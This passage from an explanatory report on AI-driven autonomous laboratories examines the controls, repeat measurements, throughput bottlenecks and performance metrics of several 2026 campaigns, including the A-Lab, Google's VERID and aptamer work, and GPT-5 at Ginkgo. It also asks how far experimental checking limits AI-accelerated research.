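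The correction is the better guide to what the samples contained, because Szymanski and colleagues had the original measurements, added by-products that the software had missed, and compared the targets with known phases. Their 36 identifications are more credible than the original 41, though they come from the team that made the first claim. These identifications show only that the target was present, and many samples also contained prominent by-products. A diffraction pattern alone is also not always enough to determine the composition. For example, Leeman and colleagues point out that the calculated pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known compound, Ni₂(PO₃)₄, so an X-ray pattern can leave it unclear whether any calcium entered the crystal.

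The critics were right about novelty. The corrected supplement lists the closest earlier report that the researchers could find for each target. Of the 42 compounds that the A-Lab or its researchers had reported making, not counting Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, 38 have an earlier report of the same or a related composition. The ICSD contains entries for 30 of these. The researchers could not identify them from the Materials Project's "theoretical" label, largely because that database contains only ordered structures. But disorder doesn't explain why MnAgO₂ was missed. Chemists had described it in 2007, and the ICSD added an ordered structure for it in 2021.

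The same list shows that the A-Lab did much better on targets with a precedent. The researchers found earlier reports for 44 of the 57 targets and none for the other 13. The A-Lab reportedly made 38 of the 44 but only four of the 13, counting the inconclusive cases and the two that needed work by hand. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 4,000. Some of the gap may come from a more thorough literature search for the compounds that critics had questioned, and some of the "related" compositions are only loosely related.

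The four compounds without a precedent are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues dispute the evidence for all four and consider the fits for the last three too poor to show anything. The 63% success rate therefore mostly measures how well the A-Lab makes compounds that chemists had already made in some form. The campaign made at most four of the 13 predicted compounds with no known relative.

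## Controls and repeat measurements when AI agents run the experiments

In the A-Lab's first campaign, separate programs planned the recipes and analyzed the diffraction patterns. Newer laboratories give jobs like these to agents, which are language models that can use software tools and act on the results. One agent may form a hypothesis, design the test and interpret the data, so a mistaken assumption can affect all three steps.

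Suppose each of the three steps has an 80% chance of exposing a particular mistake. If the chances are independent, the mistake goes undetected 0.8% of the time. If one misunderstanding affects every step in the same way, the mistake goes undetected 20% of the time.

The experiment can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the hazards. An agent that receives only the final numbers can't tell these problems from a real effect without controls. Controls are samples or comparisons that show what the result should look like if the claimed effect is absent or, for a positive control, present.

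### False hits and base rates

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 50 work. A test that detects 90% of the working candidates and wrongly passes 5% of the others will produce 45 true hits and about 48 false ones, so just under half of the hits are real.

As with the stability predictions, the result depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that are real before testing. The odds that a hit is real are

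(50/950) × (0.90/0.05) = 0.95

If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were real, the odds that a hit is real would be 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. So if an agent proposes a larger share of real candidates, a hit on the same test is more likely to be real.

The laboratory then tests all the hits a second time. If the errors in the two runs are independent, about 41 of the 45 real hits pass again, but only two or three of the 48 false ones do. About 94% of the candidates that pass twice are therefore real, but the second test misses four or five real hits.

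If the false hits come from a flaw that the second run shares, all 48 pass again. In practice, some errors are random and some are shared. If a shared flaw accounts for three of the five percentage points of false positives, about 29 false hits survive the repeat, and only 58% of the remaining hits are real. Further repeats with the same flaw would not remove those 29.

A laboratory can estimate its false-positive rate by testing samples known to lack the property being sought, but it needs many of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, it must test 59 and get no false positives. These samples must also resemble the candidates, or they may not trigger the same flaw that would produce a false positive in a candidate.

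### Seven pipettes that agreed and were wrong

Google's VERID is a software layer between an agent and a laboratory's robots. It keeps a running model of the equipment, including the volume of liquid in every well, and simulates each set of commands before the robots carry it out. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of VERID with food dyes and water.

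In one test, an agent measured dyes with a robot that has eight pipette channels. Channel 8 gave readings 28 to 47% lower than expected, while the other seven agreed with one another. The dye trough was slightly too short for eight tips, so the agent had stirred the dye with channels 1 to 7 only. When it stirred with channels 2 to 8 instead, the low reading moved to channel 1, indicating that the cause was the way the agent stirred rather than a fault in channel 8.

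Stirring had left a film of dye inside the tips. The film later washed into the wells, adding about 41% more dye than intended. Only channel 8 of the eight had been right. Swapping the channels exposed the error in one run, while repeating the original procedure would have reproduced it every time.

In another test, an operator found the cause of a dilution error. The agent was diluting dyes by half at each step, but the concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, where they picked up the densest dye and sometimes pressed against the floor. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing through the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

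Delley and colleagues also ran a blinded test in which agents had to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures from camera images. A separate instrument scored their answers, and the agents did not see the scores. One agent's average error rose from 247 to 307, on a scale where zero is perfect, as it gathered data over four cycles. It had added small amounts of concentrated dye that saturated the camera. Another agent, which inherited the first one's notes, reached an average error of 58, but it worked on a separately prepared set of mixtures, so the notes may not explain the whole improvement.

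### The myoglobin hits

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced VERID in October 2026 alongside a project that used real proteins. In that project, described in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target. The targets were thrombin, which helps blood clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle.

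The agents designed about 1,000 candidate DNA strands in each of three rounds. The laboratory mixed the strands with magnetic beads that carried the target protein, pulled out the beads with a magnet and sequenced the DNA attached to them. A strand may stick to the bead itself, so the researchers ran the procedure three times with the target and three times with bare beads. Because a strand may also stick to almost any protein, they tested strands against other proteins.

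| Myoglobin | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole pool enriched at least twofold, before correction for bare beads | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| Share of new designs that were hits after correction | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Share of binders that bound only myoglobin | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

The second round was much worse than the first, but without the controls it would have looked almost twice as good. The agents had put many G-quadruplexes into the pool, and these compact four-stranded folds stick to many things. Of the 89 binders that the laboratory compared across proteins, 72 also bound something other than myoglobin.

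More repeats of the myoglobin test would not have revealed this problem. The random DNA sequences used as negative controls did not reveal it either. They produced no hits in any round, probably because random DNA seldom folds into a G-quadruplex. The tests with bare beads and other proteins revealed the problem because they could detect this kind of stickiness.

An analysis agent traced the fault to the G-quadruplexes without human help. The agents then switched most of the third pool to other shapes. The hit rate rose to 33.5%, but more than a quarter of the binders in the cross-protein comparison still bound something else.

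Cutts and colleagues checked eight thrombin candidates one at a time by measuring fluorescence on beads. The results agreed well with the pooled test, with a correlation of 0.90, but both methods use beads and so could share some flaws. The strongest binders were modified versions of known thrombin aptamers, while the entirely new designs bound only weakly. The individual checks did not include any myoglobin candidates.

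Computer predictions could not have replaced these experiments. Boltz-2, a model that predicts how molecules fit together, did no better than chance at identifying the third round's myoglobin binders. Zhang (张, 2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (*设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*) that Google's researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

### GPT-5 at Ginkgo: a cheaper recipe

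OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks asked an agent to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up cells instead of in living ones. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues chose a green fluorescent protein as the product because its glow shows how much a reaction has made.

GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, and Ginkgo's robots mixed them. Each plate held 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells, along with positive and negative controls and known amounts of purified protein for calibration. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than a published benchmark of $698.

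The repeats were essential in a search this large. In the first round, wells with the same recipe differed so much that GPT-5 wrote notes criticising the data, and Ginkgo's staff reformulated several ingredients. This reduced the typical variation between wells to 17%, or about 8.5% for an average of four. Still, if 30,000 recipes were equally good, the selection effect would make the top-scoring one look about 35% better than average. The researchers therefore retested leading recipes, and the $422 figure comes from four reactions in small tubes.

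The comparison with the benchmark is weaker because Smith and colleagues took the benchmark's cost and yield from the earlier publication. The two recipes were therefore not tested with the same cell extract and DNA preparation or in the same laboratory. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre and the benchmark 2.39. If better extract or other local conditions caused the whole difference in yield, the new recipe would still be cheaper, at about $537 per gram, but the saving would fall to 23%. Running both recipes side by side would show how much of the difference in yield comes from the recipe itself.

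It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, staff changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the benchmark. Costs fell sharply in that round. Rerunning some earlier recipes with the new template and extract would separate the effect of GPT-5's designs from that of the new materials.

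Two of 480 plates had serious design errors. On one, GPT-5 made a unit-conversion mistake, so the wells received only glucose and ribose from its list of ingredients, and the reactions made no protein. An error that changed every yield by 10% might not be as easy to notice as a yield of zero.

### A better number and a new fact

Repeating the recipe successfully is enough to support a claim about cost, even if GPT-5's reasons for choosing the ingredients were all wrong. Testing a claim about why the recipe works requires a different experiment.

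Recipes that contained spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre in the last round, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises nucleic acids and the cell's protein-making machinery. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes contained spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. A direct test would run one recipe with and without spermidine on the same plate. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's explanations as plausible but in need of further experiments.

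An optimised yield may not hold under other conditions. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes, but only 0.29 in the small wells used for the search. When the researchers used another leading recipe to make 12 other proteins, only six were visible on a standard gel. OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the improvement for one protein in one system.

### Yeast hypotheses and their controls

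The robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an updated version of King's Eve, is meant to establish new facts. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how a logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and produced 1,933 hypotheses linking amino acids to traits such as resistance to a chemical. Language-model agents then designed the experiments. Robots grew the yeast, measured its growth and prepared samples for chemical analysis.

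A typical hypothesis was that extra arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine. The experiment compared yeast with arginine, with caffeine, with both and with neither. It also included a negative control that replaced arginine with another amino acid, alanine. Arginine and caffeine together reduced growth by 19% per millimole of arginine per litre beyond their separate effects. Alanine also reduced growth, by 32% at a dose of five millimoles per litre. Brunnsåker and colleagues consider the arginine effect specific because it was larger, but given the alanine result, part of it may be a general response to added amino acids.

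Without the alanine control, another result might have been mistaken for a surprising discovery. Extra glutamate appeared to protect yeast from formic acid, the opposite of the prediction, but alanine protected the yeast far more, so the effect was not specific to glutamate.

The researchers tested nine hypotheses, one of them with data they already had. The effect on growth matched the prediction in three cases, went the other way in three and was unclear in three. Among the six clear effects, the system predicted the direction no better than chance. The added compound also built up inside the cells, as the hypothesis required, in only one of the three successes, arginine with caffeine.

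In one success, the system used its own earlier data to hypothesise that aminoadipate, a compound related to the amino acid lysine, would protect yeast from formic acid. Growth was about 7% higher per millimole per litre than the separate effects of the two substances implied. But both are highly toxic to yeast on their own. If one has already almost stopped a culture growing, the second has little growth left to remove, which can look like protection. The aminoadipate level inside the cells also fell, although the hypothesis predicted a rise. Repeating the experiment at lower doses and in a second laboratory would make a stronger test.

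The title of the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), is too strong for these results, because people prepared solutions, moved some plates and files, and reviewed the experiments for safety. In the announcement, King describes human scientists as essential for setting priorities and interpreting findings.

### Agents that explain imperfect data

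The A-Lab's glovebox version makes materials that air would spoil. Fei, Rendy and colleagues used it to make 352 samples in a search for solids that conduct lithium ions and could be used in batteries (*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, 2026). People sealed the samples for X-ray diffraction and loaded them into the cell that measured conductivity.

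One of the GPT-5 agents looks for samples with an unexpected phase or a conductivity very different from that of similar materials, then proposes a cause and designs an experiment to test it. Another looks for patterns across many samples. Both rely on phase fits from Dara, the A-Lab's diffraction software, and some of those fits are wrong, so an agent may invent a chemical explanation for a fitting error. The follow-up experiment can expose the mistake, but refitting the diffraction pattern or repeating the scan first would save furnace time.

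Fei and colleagues report that the success rate, counting samples with both good conductivity and high purity, rose from 1.33% in the agents' first 75 proposals to 5.33% in the last 75, or from one sample to four. If the true success rate had not changed, chance would produce an increase at least this large about 18% of the time, so the campaign is weak evidence that the agents learned to choose better compositions. The four successes can still be useful materials if repeat measurements confirm their properties.

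SynAgent, a system at the University of Tokyo, guards against overconfidence by testing conditions it predicts will fail. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) used it to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. The agent chose the temperature and had to record a prediction before each of 18 experiments. It measured how well ordered each film was using the ratio of two diffraction peak heights.

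The agent first expected 600 °C to be nearly ideal, but the ratio was only 0.001, so it concluded that the best temperature must be lower. It then tried 700 °C, where its new theory predicted failure, and measured a ratio of 35.6. Later it predicted 0.2 at 650 °C and measured 54.9. An optimiser that followed the revised theory would have searched below 600 °C, where every film turned out to be disordered.

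Fifteen of the 18 predictions were right, but that doesn't measure the agent's reliability, because some of them were easy. Once the agent knew that films failed at 600 °C, for example, it was easy to predict failure at 250 °C. The best ratio was 61.6 at 670 °C. The ratio was 60.2 at 660 °C, 55.0 at 680 °C and 58.2 at 690 °C, an uneven sequence that suggests the ratio may vary by several units from one film to the next. The data clearly support 650 to 690 °C as a good range, but repeat films would be needed to show that 670 °C is the best temperature within it.

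The agent also wrote the code that analysed its images and diffraction patterns, so a coding error could have affected every later decision. Takahara and colleagues checked the image measurements by hand, and the results agreed. They deliberately chose a material whose behaviour is well known, so the campaign is a good test of the method but not a source of new facts about the material.

### Which checks each campaign had

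The six campaigns used different safeguards, and a check that suits one kind of claim may do little for another.

| Campaign | Blanks or controls | Repeats | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERID, dyes | Blank readings and swapped pipette channels | Replicate wells | Blinded mixtures, scored by a separate instrument |
| Google, aptamers | Bare beads, random DNA and other proteins | Three runs | Eight thrombin candidates tested individually |
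| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Positive and negative controls on each plate | Four wells per recipe | Leading recipes retested in other containers; one recipe tried on 12 other proteins |
| Chalmers, yeast | A different amino acid, and yeast without the stressor | Replicate cultures | One follow-up hypothesis tested in a new experiment |
| A-Lab glovebox | Comparison with similar samples | No repeat step in the agents' design loop | Follow-up samples to test proposed causes |
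| SynAgent | Temperatures at which it expected failure | One film at each of the best temperatures | Predictions recorded before each experiment |

The blinded mixtures are the closest of these to a held-out test, because the agents could not see or influence the scoring. None of the six campaigns has reported that an independent laboratory confirmed its main result.

Anthropic had an outside laboratory test proteins designed by its Claude models. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a single prompt that gave the general steps of a design campaign without specifying where a protein should bind or what its sequence should be. For a benchmark of several Claude versions, Anthropic sent designs for 16 targets to Adaptyv, a company that runs automated protein tests, so the agent that proposed a protein did not measure how well it bound. But a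 protein that sticks to Adaptyv's equipment could pass every repeat there, so an important result would still need testing by a second laboratory that uses a different method.

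## What limits the number of experiments

Controls, repeats and outside tests all use up some of the limited number of experiments a laboratory can run. Yang argues in *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* that physical testing will become the main bottleneck as AI models propose more materials. According to *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), a scientist might propose a handful of follow-up experiments a week, while an AI agent can propose hundreds of variants an hour.

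### A powder laboratory as a production line

A laboratory works like a production line, so its slowest station sets its pace. If station i holds nᵢ samples at once and each sample stays there for a time tᵢ, the throughput is

R = f × min(nᵢ/tᵢ)

where min picks the station with the lowest rate and f is the fraction of samples that give a usable result.

The A-Lab's four furnaces hold eight samples each, for a total of 32. At the heating rates that Szymanski and colleagues report, a recipe at 900 °C takes about seven hours, including the four-hour hold. If cooling takes another five hours, the full cycle is 12 hours. The table also assumes that an expert needs 30 minutes to review a sample, and it leaves out loading times.

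| Station | Samples at once | Time per sample | Samples per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnaces | 32 | 12 hours | 64 |
| Diffractometer | 1 | 8 minutes | 180 |
| Dara, the phase-analysis software | 1 | 89 seconds | 970 |
| One expert, working eight hours a day | 1 | 30 minutes | 16 |

Without expert review, the furnaces limit the A-Lab to 64 samples a day. Instant cooling would raise that only to 110. Heating also seems to be the bottleneck in practice. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024), which describes the A-Lab's control software, reports that people often heat samples in separate furnaces to raise throughput. Adding furnaces helps until another station becomes the slowest. Twelve furnaces could heat 192 samples a day, but the diffractometer could scan only 180.

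Expert review is a much tighter limit. If each sample takes 30 minutes to review, 100 samples a day require 50 person-hours, more than six experts can do in eight-hour days. One expert would need 22 working days to review the 353 samples from the A-Lab's first campaign, which the robots finished in 17 days. For one expert to keep up with 64 samples a day, software would have to assess three quarters of them without expert review. A laboratory that speeds up its robots must therefore hire more reviewers or accept more unreviewed results.

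### Waiting for equipment and for results

The A-Lab's first campaign averaged 21 samples a day, about a third of what the furnaces could handle. One likely reason is that samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating programme, so some places stay empty. By mid-2024, the lab had completed 505 heating runs and recovered powder from 2,818 samples, according to Fei and colleagues. This is an average of about 5.6 samples per run, although most runs had room for eight.

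Another likely reason is that the software often needs the result of one experiment to plan the next. ARROWS³, the A-Lab's active-learning algorithm, first tests a new set of precursors at a low temperature, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. This can take four consecutive runs of half a day each, or two days in total, no matter how many furnaces are free. Ceder, the A-Lab's leader, said in Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) that iterating rapidly matters more than working in parallel.

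Waiting takes up even more of the time in some other kinds of synthesis. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) describes a robotic platform for making metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms and organic molecules. Dispensing the ingredients takes one minute. The reaction takes between 30 minutes and 48 hours, every wash includes a 24-hour rest, and drying takes another 24 hours. A sample that needs three washes therefore takes more than four days, even with the shortest reaction. The robot arm spends only about eight minutes of that time adding and removing liquid, so a faster arm would save almost no time.

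The platform's heating blocks hold 32 vials, but the four vials in a block must be at the same temperature. Pressure builds up during the reaction, so the whole block has to cool before the robot can safely remove any vial. The centrifuge cannot take another vial once it is spinning. McDannald and colleagues wrote scheduling software that looks for the order of tasks that finishes a batch soonest under these constraints. It planned a batch of 16 syntheses in 28 seconds.

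Scheduling can save a lot of time when instruments would otherwise stand idle. The system in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) cut one search from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7 by running procedures in parallel. A laboratory can also duplicate only the slow station. The one in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* has five 3D printers arranged around one robot arm, one scale and one machine that compresses the printed parts.

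### Breakdowns and supplies

Fei and colleagues counted how often each task at the A-Lab ran into an error, and how often the error ended the task.

| Task | Any error | Error that ended the task |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing powders | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Heating in a box furnace | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Grinding and recovering the powder | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| X-ray diffraction | 4.7% | 1.2% |

If every error that ends a task also loses the samples in that task, about 92.5% of samples get through all four tasks, which reduces the furnaces' output from 64 samples a day to 59. If the laboratory reserves one place in each tray of eight for a control and runs every recipe three times, it can test 17 recipes a day.

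About three quarters of the errors in grinding and diffraction did not end the task, compared with only 15% of heating errors, partly because the operators had written many more recovery routines for grinding and diffraction. Heating errors also reduce the number of experiments the most. A failed run can spoil eight samples at once, and the laboratory cannot make up the lost furnace time because the furnaces are the slowest station. If a furnace jams at midnight and nobody fixes it until eight in the morning, it loses two thirds of a 12-hour cycle.

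Supplies also run out. People load the A-Lab's vials, crucibles and grinding balls by hand before each campaign, along with bottles that hold 50 to 100 grams of each powder. If a recipe uses two grams of a common ingredient, a 50-gram bottle lasts for 25 samples. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) recommend reporting how long a laboratory has run with and without human help. Their own droplet reactor could run for a month with help but only two days without it, because one ingredient went bad within that time.

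The available ingredients limit which experiments a laboratory can run, however many furnaces it has. Berkeley Lab says the A-Lab stocks about 200 precursors. In the first campaign, the laboratory used only simple precursors that are stable in air, and Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes left it with only routes that pass through very stable intermediates.

### Measurement quality and slow tests

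A laboratory can measure more samples by spending less time on each, but the data get noisier. Random noise in a diffraction scan, relative to the signal, falls with the square root of the scan time, so halving the noise takes a scan four times as long. Longer scans lower throughput only if samples then arrive faster than the diffractometer can measure them. When the furnaces deliver 64 samples a day, the A-Lab's diffractometer has 22.5 minutes for each. The laboratory could double its eight-minute scans and still have more than six minutes to change samples. Shortening the scans to two minutes would make the data noisier without increasing throughput, because the furnaces would still deliver only 64 samples a day.

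Volk and Abolhasani simulated a search with six adjustable variables and found that the algorithm performed worse when they added noise to the results. They warn that producing more data often cannot make up for imprecise experiments. They suggest measuring precision by repeating one set of conditions, with a randomly chosen experiment before each repeat. Running identical experiments back to back can give a biased estimate because conditions in a real search keep changing.

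A machine's demonstrated throughput can be much lower than its potential throughput. One droplet reactor could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but it took only about 100 when the reactions were slow.

Measuring some properties takes far longer than making the sample. A battery cell that needs one hour to charge and one to discharge takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days, to complete 1,000 cycles. A laboratory that made 64 new cells a day would need more than 5,300 test channels to start testing each one immediately. If its software waited for the full results before choosing the next cells, the laboratory could complete only four rounds of experiments a year.

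### Learning more from each experiment

Throughput measures how many experiments a laboratory completes, not how much it learns from them. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures of learning. Both compare a search guided by active learning with a baseline search.

The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments each search needs to reach the same result:

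AF = n(reference)/n(active learning)

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

EF = best result(active learning)/best result(reference)

For example, suppose an active-learning search reaches a yield of 80% after 10 experiments. If random search takes 60 experiments to reach the same yield, the acceleration factor is 6. If random search reaches 60% after 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 80/60, or 1.33.

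The most common baseline is random search, partly because its performance is easy to predict. If a fraction p of all possible experiments would reach the goal, random search has a 50% chance of reaching it within ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) experiments. If one experiment in 100 would reach the goal, this is 69 experiments. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce this to about 12.

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% measured performance against a baseline. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher in searches with more variables. Enhancement factors peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then fell, because a random search eventually finds good results too.

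An enhancement factor depends heavily on the material. If the median yield across all possible experiments is 50% and the best is 90%, no algorithm can achieve a factor above 1.8 against a typical random search. Factors based on the measured property were between 1 and 2. Some studies instead counted the good candidates each search found, which gave factors as high as 23.

The baseline matters just as much for acceleration factors. The table groups the 33 factors listed in the review by what the researchers compared their method with.

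| Baseline | Number of factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or other evenly spread samples | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | both 1.3 |

The baseline does not explain all of these differences, because the studies also cover different materials. But the two comparisons with people gave the lowest factors. One of them tested random search rather than active learning. In the other, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best synthesis temperature, and the algorithm needed 10. The factor of 100 comes from a simulation in which an algorithm needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

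The acceleration factor also depends on the chosen goal. One laboratory that tested 3D-printed structures had a factor of 18 against a grid search when the goal was to reach the grid's best result, and 56 when the goal was to reach the best result that the algorithm found within a time limit.

People can also do better than an algorithm at first and worse later. In another comparison in the review, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

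In some searches, a language model may need fewer experiments than Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses experiments using a model of the earlier results and its uncertainty. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compared the two using a robot that mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum, and the language-model agent needed fewer rounds. Both used the same robot and measuring instrument, so the gain came from better choices of experiment. However, this was one simple task, with six campaigns of 48 rounds each.

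Running fewer experiments does not always save time. Suppose a random search tests 100 battery cells at once and finishes in 83 days. Active learning with an acceleration factor of 5 needs 20 cells, but testing them in five rounds of four takes 417 days. The review includes battery-lifetime searches with factors of 2 and 5, but the researchers replayed those searches on existing data, so the algorithm did not have to wait for results.

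### Why the published counts are hard to compare

Published rates for the A-Lab differ by a factor of about 30.

| Figure | Samples per day |
|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab's stated capacity, April 2023 | 100 to 200 |
| Most samples submitted in one day, February 2024 | 149 |
| First campaign, 353 recipes in 17 days | 21 |
| Average over about a year and a half, 3,500 samples | 6 |

These figures measure different things. A laboratory can accept 149 samples in a day but take several days to process them. The long-term average includes maintenance and idle days, which a capacity figure leaves out.

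Berkeley Lab also says that the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person. Together with its figure of 100 to 200 samples a day, this implies that a person processes about two. By that standard, the first campaign was about ten times as fast as a person, and the long-term average was about three times as fast. The long-term comparison slightly understates the A-Lab's advantage, because no chemist makes two samples every day for a year and a half. Scientific American's 2026 feature puts the A-Lab's speed at roughly 100 times a human researcher's, but gives no baseline, and the figure refers to how fast the laboratory iterates, not how many materials it confirms.

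According to the same feature, Recursion, a drug-discovery company, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. That is about 15,000 times the A-Lab's weekly rate in its first campaign, but the experiments are too different for the ratio to mean much. Recursion grows cells in plates with 1,536 tiny wells, treats the cells and photographs them through a microscope. If each well counts as an experiment, 2.2 million a week is one plate every seven minutes. The A-Lab has to mix, bake and grind several grams of powder for each sample.

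Chris Gibson, Recursion's chief executive, writes in the company's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that its laboratories mainly produce data to train AI models, but that in the near future they will mainly check the models' predictions. Most of the 2.2 million experiments may therefore not test a particular claim. The numbers are far smaller when Recursion needs new molecules. One of its cancer drug candidates required making 136 molecules over almost 12 months.

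*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes that throughput reports state how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel, and how much failed attempts and retries reduce throughput. It also advises against using direct ratios to compare unequal workloads. None of the A-Lab figures in the table comes with all of this information.

### Attempts to raise the limit

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an AI agent that would reduce both the number of rounds and the cost of each. The agent would use the literature, earlier results and the laboratory's constraints to rule out poor experiments. It would also estimate expensive measurements from cheap ones and request the expensive measurement only when the estimate was uncertain.

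In a laboratory that 3D-prints metal parts, for example, a quick hardness test can predict how much pulling force an alloy withstands, which would otherwise require a slower test. But a part may contain hidden pores that make it break early without affecting its hardness. The AI agent would therefore need to recognise when its estimate is unreliable, which is difficult for materials unlike those in its training data.

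If the quick test takes five minutes, the slow one takes two hours, and one sample in five needs both, the average testing time per sample falls from 120 minutes to 29. This raises throughput only if measurement is the slowest station. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory and have not reported any results. Faster experiments would also not help an agent that ignores feedback when it chooses what to test next. Hur and Lee cite evidence that some language-model agents do this, as they made the same choices when researchers shuffled the experimental results.

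Another limit is the time engineers spend preparing a laboratory for a new kind of experiment. The self-building laboratory that Aspuru-Guzik's group described in November 2026 aims to reduce it. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a simulation of the laboratory, write control programs and test them on the real robots. In about 90 minutes, it built a simulation and a model of 28 fluid channels for an existing machine that runs light-driven reactions in thin tubes. In another test, it designed a missing vial holder, 3D-printed it and had a robot arm install it.

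The system also prepared a plate of 96 mixtures to make quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, and moved it between instruments. Once the plate was in the reader, the chemistry still took eight hours. The agent reasoned and acted too slowly for the chemical work, so the system saved successful sequences as ordinary programs that could run without it.

People still had to supervise. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a step had worked. An operator had to help it find the right needle depth, and people had to settle disagreements between agents. Aspuru-Guzik's group has not yet measured how much engineering time the system saves. It could raise throughput by adding equipment at the slowest station, but so far the only hardware it has built is a vial holder.

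## What experimental checking does to the speed of AI-accelerated research

Better robots and schedules speed up only the experimental part of a research project. AI models that read papers, write code and analyse data mainly speed up the rest. How much sooner the project finishes depends on how much of its time each part takes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the limit for programs that can run only partly in parallel. The same reasoning applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster. If a share p of the time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

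S = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose experiments take 60% of a project, and reading, planning, analysis and writing take the other 40%.

| Change | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the experiments twice as fast | 80% | 1.25 |
| Everything except the experiments instantaneous | 60% | 1.67 |
| Only the experiments ten times faster | 46% | 2.17 |
| Experiments ten times faster, everything else instantaneous | 6% | 16.7 |

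No improvement in reading, planning or writing can speed this project up by more than a factor of 1.67. The speedup in the last row is much higher because each change removes the limit on the other's effect.

In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists estimated how much AI could raise research output. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the main figures in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026). In chemistry, materials science, biomedicine and agriculture, 38 to 41% of research hours go to work that people must do by hand. If AI did everything else, output would rise three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, and 15- to 16-fold in statistics and computer science. Full adoption of today's AI would multiply output by an estimated 1.41 in chemistry and 2.02 in statistics.

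The ceiling of about 16 is the ratio of labour cost to computing cost. The economists assume that an AI agent costs $30 an hour and needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of a researcher's work, so $6 of computing replaces $95 of labour. If 40% of the work stays manual and the rest becomes 16 times cheaper, Amdahl's law gives a gain of only 2.3. The economists' figure is higher, presumably because researchers can partly make up for scarce laboratory time by doing more of the cheaper work, such as deeper analysis of each sample. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) notes that these are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts, and that language models generated most of the key measures.

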